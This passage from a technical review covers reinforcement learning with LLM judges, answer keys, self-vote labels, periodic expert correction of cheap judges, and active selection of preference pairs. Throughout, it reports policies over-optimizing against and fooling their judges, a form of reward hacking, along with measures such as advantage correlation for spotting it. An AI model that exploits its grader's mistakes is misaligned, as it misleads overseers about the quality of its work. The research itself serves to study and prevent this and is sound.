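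This seems to contradict Zhou, whose policy fooled its judge on questions it had never seen. The results probably differ because Zhou's policy also wrote out its working, and a convincing way of presenting a mistake can carry over to any problem. An answer such as "Vienna" is too short to include that kind of presentation. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer does carry over, since long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs when a grader accepted long wrong answers.

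### An answer key, a reference and the policy's own vote

The next table compares graders on PopQA. Reward, on a scale from 0 to 100, is what the policy would earn on new questions if the grader were always right. The last two columns give the share of known former-state capitals that each policy refused.

| Trained with | Reward, Qwen2.5 | Reward, Llama | Capitals refused, Qwen2.5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
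| Nothing | 65.3 | 80.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reference | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 judge shown the reference | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| The policy's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 judge, no reference, default | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 judge, no reference, 35% cut | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

The own vote builds an answer key from the untrained policy's answers, without labels or a judge. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. If not, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across both policies and all three datasets, this method scored an average of 0.2 points below the real answer key, well within the margin of error.

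It failed in one of the six combinations, Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA. The model was overconfident, and about 29 of the 32 samples had to agree before its answers were right half the time. With the limit at 20, it finished 3.4 points behind the answer key. A stricter limit of 27 fixed this, but finding the right limit requires a sample of labelled answers.

The votes also stayed fixed throughout training. A vote recomputed from the changing policy can reinforce its own mistakes. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained this way on competition problems that it almost always got wrong. Its answers gradually became nearly unanimous, and its accuracy fell to zero. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that such training can also improve a policy at first and then collapse.

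### What the reference fixed, and what it barely added

Showing the judge a reference kept the policies from losing the former-state capitals, though mostly indirectly. At the default threshold, the policies lost no capitals even without a reference, but the judge accepted so many mistakes that Qwen2.5 went on to answer 31 of every 100 new PopQA questions wrongly and Llama 18. With a reference, the same judge at the same threshold reduced these numbers to 7 and 9. The judge could now separate right answers from wrong ones without a strict threshold, which would have rejected answers that were probably right.

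When Yue and Vance forced the reference-guided judge to the 35% cut anyway, much of the loss returned. By their counts, Llama refused about 73% of the known former-state capitals and Qwen2.5 about 24%. Random rejections of similar severity account for all of Qwen2.5's loss and most of Llama's.

The reference helped the policies much less in learning which questions to abstain on. The researchers compared each trained policy with its untrained version, which abstained equally often, on the questions where its 32 samples agreed least. Policies trained with the reference-guided judge beat this baseline by 1.0 point on average, and those trained with the answer key fell 0.8 points short of it. Neither kind of training clearly improved on the baseline, but the trained policies need only one answer per question instead of 32.

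After training with the reference-guided judge, 1.9% of answers changed from wrong to right and 1.1% from right to wrong. With the policy's own vote, which adds no outside knowledge, the figures were 0.8% and 1.1%. Access to the reference therefore led to about one extra corrected answer in a hundred, though the margin of error on that difference just reaches zero.

Such a small gain makes sense for trivia, because learning the capital of one country doesn't reveal the capital of another, whereas a method that works on one mathematics problem often works on the next. Accuracy on new problems rose by 3 to 5 points with true answers as the reward in the experiments by Zhou, Wang (for the larger policy) and Agnihotri and Kapoor. Yue and Vance also held their policies close to the starting model, which limits how much any grader can change them.

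How the grader uses a reference also matters. On NQ-open, the third trivia dataset, the answer key simply matched text against short references, and it rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a separate audit counted as right. The rejections affected every kind of question, so the policies learned to refuse in general. Four of six Qwen2.5 runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything, and Llama scored 59.8, slightly below its untrained 61.1. A judge that read the same references but allowed for different wording raised Llama's score to 65.1, though one of the two Qwen2.5 runs trained with that judge also collapsed.

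## A cheap judge corrected by occasional expert feedback

Human experts can tell a good short story or research plan from a bad one, but they can't score every response during training. Developers can have a cheap judge score every response and ask an expert to review a sample from time to time. They then use the expert's comments to correct the judge before the policy exploits the judge's mistakes too much.

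### Weekly updates with human raters

This arrangement is older than LLM judges. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices. The crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. About once a week, the researchers updated the reward model and the policy, then gave the new policy to the crowdworkers, who then chose between its replies.

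One of their experiments shows why a reward model needs updating. They split a fixed set of preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and used the other only to evaluate it. The two models' scores were similar until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the training reward model scored the policy higher than the evaluation model did.

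Crowdworkers preferred the assistants trained with weekly updates to those trained on fixed data, and the new data contained more high-quality responses. Bai and colleagues also compared the two approaches using equal amounts of data, since weekly collection otherwise gives the policy more to learn from. Meta also collected preferences for Llama 2 (2023) in stages.

### Written criticism from an expert

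*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) applies the same pattern to an LLM judge, using written criticism instead of choices. The policy always trains on new responses but the judge becomes outdated, whereas in semi-online DPO the evaluator stays the same and the responses become outdated.

The experiments used two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic, and Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment for each. Each model also served as the cheap judge of its own work. The expert was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of a response and then scored it from 0 to 100.

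A language model can read far more than a person, so the researchers could also measure what constant expert supervision would achieve. They trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 verdicts. The expert's average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then rated every other method by the share of this improvement that it achieved, the *performance gap recovered*:

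$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score with constant expert supervision} - \text{score before training}}$$

For stories, a PGR of 35% means a gain of about 14 points. The top of the scale depends partly on judgement, because the policies' outputs became repetitive with longer training and the researchers decided by hand where to stop.

When the policy was trained with the cheap judge and no correction, the expert's score rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred updates, even though the judge had the same grading instructions as the expert. Ye and Benton had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 updates and counted the last copy saved before the decline. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans. The expert therefore gave even the "uncorrected" judge some help by determining when to stop.

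### Rewriting the judge's instructions

The first way to correct the judge changes its prompt and leaves its weights alone. For stories, the cycle went as follows:

1. Sample new stories from the policy and have the expert critique and score them.
2. Write a grading rubric from ten of these examples, which also show how the cheap judge graded the same stories. Do this 20 times, then keep the three rubrics whose scores best match the expert's on 800 other stories.
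3. Train the policy for 50 updates on the combined scores from these rubrics.
4. Have the expert score about 100 new stories. If the average has not fallen by more than one standard deviation, repeat step 3. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Most of the expert's work went into choosing between rubrics and checking the policy. Only ten examples went into each rubric.

After four rounds and about 3,000 expert verdicts, the story policy had recovered up to 35% of the gap, nearly all of it in the first round. Under later rubrics, almost every story scored near the maximum, which left GRPO little to learn from. Ye and Benton suspect that new instructions influence the judge's verdicts less and less once a policy has optimized against that judge. For plans, three rounds recovered about 35%, no better than the 39% recovered with the uncorrected judge.

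Showing the judge the same complete examples of the expert's grading in every prompt worked even less well. With separate examples for each story topic, the policy again recovered about 35%, using roughly 5,000 verdicts. This did not help with the plans.

### Fine-tuning the judge

The second way is to train the judge's weights. The judge first learns to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores on responses from the starting model. Every few hundred updates, the expert grades a new batch from the current policy, and the judge trains on those grades too.

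| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 8% | 39% |
| Improving the policy's own prompt, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Judge with rewritten instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert verdicts | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

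In the smallest of the story runs, the expert graded 3,000 stories at the start and 1,500 more every 500 updates. The policy wrote 64 stories per update, or 32,000 between corrections, so the expert graded about one in 21.

That is a large reduction, but it would still be a lot of work for a person. If 3,000 verdicts is a 50-fold reduction, constant supervision took about 150,000 verdicts, and a 20-fold reduction leaves about 7,500. At ten minutes per story, those would take a person 1,250 hours. Far fewer verdicts may not be enough, because in this setting fine-tuning on a few examples made the judge agree with the expert less than before. Agreement improved only with thousands of examples and repeated passes over them.

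Ye and Benton also tested whether the judge needs feedback on the policy's later responses. They trained a new story policy, starting from the original model, against each of the judges from successive rounds. The judges from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the judge from the first round, which had seen only the starting model's stories, did not. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on responses close to the starting model's, and the difference appeared only after several hundred updates.

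### Critiques and scores

The judge may be able to learn from the expert's critiques alone. In another version, the researchers showed the judge only the expert's critique and had it write its own grading. They discarded gradings that mentioned the critique, then trained the judge to produce the remaining ones without seeing it. This worked as well as training on both critiques and scores, recovering about 80% of the gap. Human experts could therefore write comments without having to give each story a precise score.

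A judge trained to predict only scores, without critiques, did much worse. Although it had as much data as the largest run, it was no longer useful after 200 updates. New scores restored its agreement with the expert, but in every round the policy over-optimized against it again within 200 updates.

Ye and Benton take this as evidence for the value of written feedback. But the scores-only judge also gave its score immediately, while the other judges wrote out an assessment first. In Liu and colleagues' long runs, the judges that policies visibly hacked were those without written reasoning, so the lack of reasoning could explain part of the difference. Testing a judge that reasons in writing but learns only from scores would separate the two explanations.

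### Advantage correlation as a warning sign

A developer would like to know how long a judge will stay useful before training a policy against it. Ye and Benton measured how well the judge and the expert agree on which responses to the same prompt are better or worse than average:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[A_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{judge}} \mid x\right]}{\sigma[A_{\text{expert}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{judge}} \mid x]}\right]$$

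Here $A$ is a response's score minus the average for its prompt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the expert gives four stories 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the judge gives them 70, 60, 80 and 90. The judge scores the stories 20 points higher on average and swaps the order of the two weakest, and the correlation is 0.8. The 20-point difference has no effect because subtracting the average removes it, as in GRPO.

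The reason to expect this number to be informative is a simple approximation. If an update changes each response's probability in proportion to the judge's advantage, the expert's average score changes by about

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{judge}}\right]$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score and $\eta$ the size of the update. A positive correlation should then mean that training helps.

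Rubrics with a higher correlation at the start usually produced better policies, so the correlation was a fair guide for choosing between them. It fell as training went on, and fell faster with judges that were easier to exploit. The scores-only judge, for example, lost its agreement within a few hundred updates. Tracking the correlation during a run can therefore give a developer reason to collect more feedback.

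The correlation was less reliable as a forecast. Judges with graded examples in their prompts could reach a high correlation and still fail sooner than judges with rubrics. In later rounds of the rubric experiment, the expert's score sometimes fell even though the correlation was positive. Estimates based on the approximation also wrongly predicted improvement in most of these cases.

One weakness of the correlation is that it ignores how much the expert's scores vary between responses to the same prompt. Suppose that on nine out of ten prompts, the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the judge's scores have a correlation of 1 with them. On the tenth, the standard deviation is 40 points and the correlation is −1. The average correlation is 0.8. But if the judge's advantages have the same spread on every prompt, the approximation gives an average change proportional to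 $(9 \times 2 - 40)/10 = -2.2$, so the policy gets worse.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers' more exact estimates, which used the gradients and kept these differences in size, also missed or underestimated declines. The researchers suggest that quality improves slowly but can collapse suddenly when a policy starts to write incoherent or very long responses. A formula for small changes would miss such a collapse.

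Estimating the correlation well also requires many expert verdicts, about a thousand, which is a third of the number the whole rubric experiment used for stories.

### An expert that is also a language model

In these experiments, the expert, Opus 4.1, wrote the critiques that trained the judge and also scored the final result, so it is not a held-out evaluator. If Opus 4.1 overrates a certain kind of story, the judge can learn to overrate it too, and the policy's higher score for writing such stories will count as progress. The reasoning-judge experiment had the same weakness. Ye and Benton report no human ratings of the stories or plans.

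Each method was run once or twice, and runs with the same data but different random seeds could differ considerably. The gap between 8% and 80% for stories is too large for this variation to matter, but a four-point difference, such as the one between the uncorrected judge and the rewritten instructions for Haiku, could easily be chance.

### Choosing which pairs to label

If expert verdicts are scarce, it seems sensible to use them on the most informative responses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to choose those responses. For each prompt, 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters wrote one response each. A reward model with 20 small scoring heads rated every response, with the heads' average as the quality estimate $r$ and their standard deviation $\sigma$ as its uncertainty. The system picked two responses per prompt,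 and a large Qwen3 judge labelled them. After each batch of 64 prompts, the reward model trained on the new labels before the next batch began.

The collection is online in that each batch of labels influences the next choice. But the responses come from models other than the policy, which trains on the finished dataset with DPO.

Take five invented responses with these estimates:

| Response | Estimated quality | Uncertainty |
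|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| D | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| E | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A method called InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is least certain, here C and D. Double Thompson sampling draws a random value for each response from its plausible range and takes the winners of two draws, which gives A and B. DeltaUCB, one of the team's own methods, looks for the largest gap that is still plausible. It maximizes

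$$(r_j + \beta\sigma_j) - (r_k - \beta\sigma_k)$$

over all pairs of responses $j$ and $k$, where $\beta$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. With $\beta = 1$, it picks A and E, whose gap could be as large as 3.2. The team's other method, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), takes the best response from one random draw and the worst from another, so it pairs A or B with E.

Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy and a separate reward model on each dataset. They tested the policy on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat, and the reward model on RewardBench 2. The table shows improvements in points over the untrained model.

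| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Average score, chosen and rejected | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.5 and 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.7 and 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.9 and 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 4.9 and 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.8 and 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.7 and 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
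| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 4.5 and 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The policy learned most from pairs with a large difference in quality. It learned little from pairs of two excellent responses, and least from the most uncertain pairs.

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random ones. About half of the average gain with DRTS came from the chat benchmark, AlpacaEval. In five repeated runs, the policies gained 11.4 points on average with DRTS and 10.1 with DeltaUCB, so the figures in the table are somewhat higher than a typical run would give.

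The last row of the table makes the case for active choice less clear. The pairs in that row needed no judge, because the 32-billion-parameter model's response was assumed to be better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. Training on these pairs produced the best policy but a poor reward model.

The choice of loss also changes the result. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the frozen starting model, policies gained 18.1 points from DRTS pairs and 16.6 from random ones, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. When InfoMax was used with IPO, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark fell from 76% to nearly zero.

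Actively choosing which response pairs to label reduces labeling more than it reduces computation. Generating 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, judging them all took another 600, and selecting pairs took 32. A developer who judges only the chosen pairs avoids most of the judging time but still has to generate every response. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models kept most of the benefit, gaining 9.0 points compared with 11.2 for all 30 models in the same test. The 15 largest models alone gained only 1.7 points because their responses were too similar in quality.

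### A better benchmark score, worse labels

Melikidze and colleagues considered labelling with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, instead of the Qwen3 judge. The reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2 (83.9% against the judge's 74.4%), but policies trained on its labels were significantly worse in early experiments, so the team chose the judge. They give no figures for those policies. In the reasoning-judge experiment, agreement on a fixed test set also did not predict which judge would train the best policy.

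Their judge gave its scores without written reasoning, which made it about 15 times as fast. They report that reasoning lowered its accuracy from 76.7% to 73.5%. However, this measure counts every tie as a mistake, and the reasoning judge gave equal scores in 11.3% of pairs. If a tie counts as half right, the reasoning judge's accuracy is 79.2%. Ties are a drawback when every pair needs a winner, but they don't show that reasoning made the judge's verdicts worse.

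### Why careful selection helped in one study and not the other

Ye and Benton also tried to choose informative responses. From a pool of about 100 stories, they picked either those on which the cheap judge's repeated scores varied most or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced judge prompts that matched the expert better than prompts written from random stories. Two prompts written from the same stories differed more from each other than the selection methods' averages did.

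The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both of these selection rules select difficult cases, much as InfoMax does, and InfoMax didn't clearly help either. The reward model trained on its pairs beat the one trained on random pairs by 1.9 points, just below the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Ye and Benton did not test the rule that worked, which selects for large differences in quality.

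They also measured only the judge's agreement with the expert and did not train policies on the selected feedback. The largest gains from DRTS and DeltaUCB were in the policy, and the evidence that they improve a reward model is weaker. In the five repeated runs, their reward models gained 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as in the single run with random pairs. However, the repeated runs may have used settings tuned for the policy.

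The source of the responses probably matters too. Responses from a pool that includes models of 0.5 and 671 billion parameters differ more than responses from a single policy usually do. When Oh and colleagues chose among pairs from the policy itself, careful selection did not consistently beat random selection. Active selection may therefore help an online loop less than the results from the mixed pool suggest.

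### People and judges weigh citations differently

Expert feedback can only correct what the expert notices, so it matters whether a language model responds to the same features of an answer as a person does. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared LLM judges with people on answers to scientific questions. The larger of their two datasets, SciArena, has 12,249 pairs of answers labelled with researchers' preferences. Four LLM judges evaluated the same pairs, with the answers shown in both orders.

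The team estimated how several features of an answer relate to its chance of winning. They measured the diversity of its citations by their entropy,

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source $i$. Four citations to four different papers have a diversity of 2, and four citations to the same paper have a diversity of 0. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, when an answer's lead over the other on one feature grows by one standard deviation. Figures in brackets are not clearly different from zero.

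| Evaluator | More diverse citations | More citations | Longer answer | More unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

All four judges favoured diverse citations about three to four times as strongly as people did. They differed widely on the number of citations, so replacing one judge with another could change what a policy learns about citing. These are correlations, and some other quality of the answers may explain part of them.

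On the smaller dataset, ResearchQA, people marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Such mismatches had no clear effect on the judges' verdicts. The human figures come from only 169 pairs, but the effect was large, at about 10 points.

Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists. When they scrambled the words in the titles or changed the publication years, the judges preferred the altered answer 6 to 20 points less often. Incorrect past years lowered that rate more than future years did, even though a paper cannot have been published in the future. Pairing titles with the wrong URLs lowered it by at most 4 points. The judges were therefore sensitive to how the references looked, but it is unclear how much the references' validity affected their choices.

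Unlike the human raters, the judges could not open the cited papers. A policy trained against one of these judges might learn to cite more sources whether or not they support its claims, though Hou and colleagues did not train any policies. A warning in the prompt may not prevent this, because telling the judges to ignore length left 97% to 99% of their verdicts on SciArena unchanged. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges tools to read the cited documents, which would make each verdict slower.
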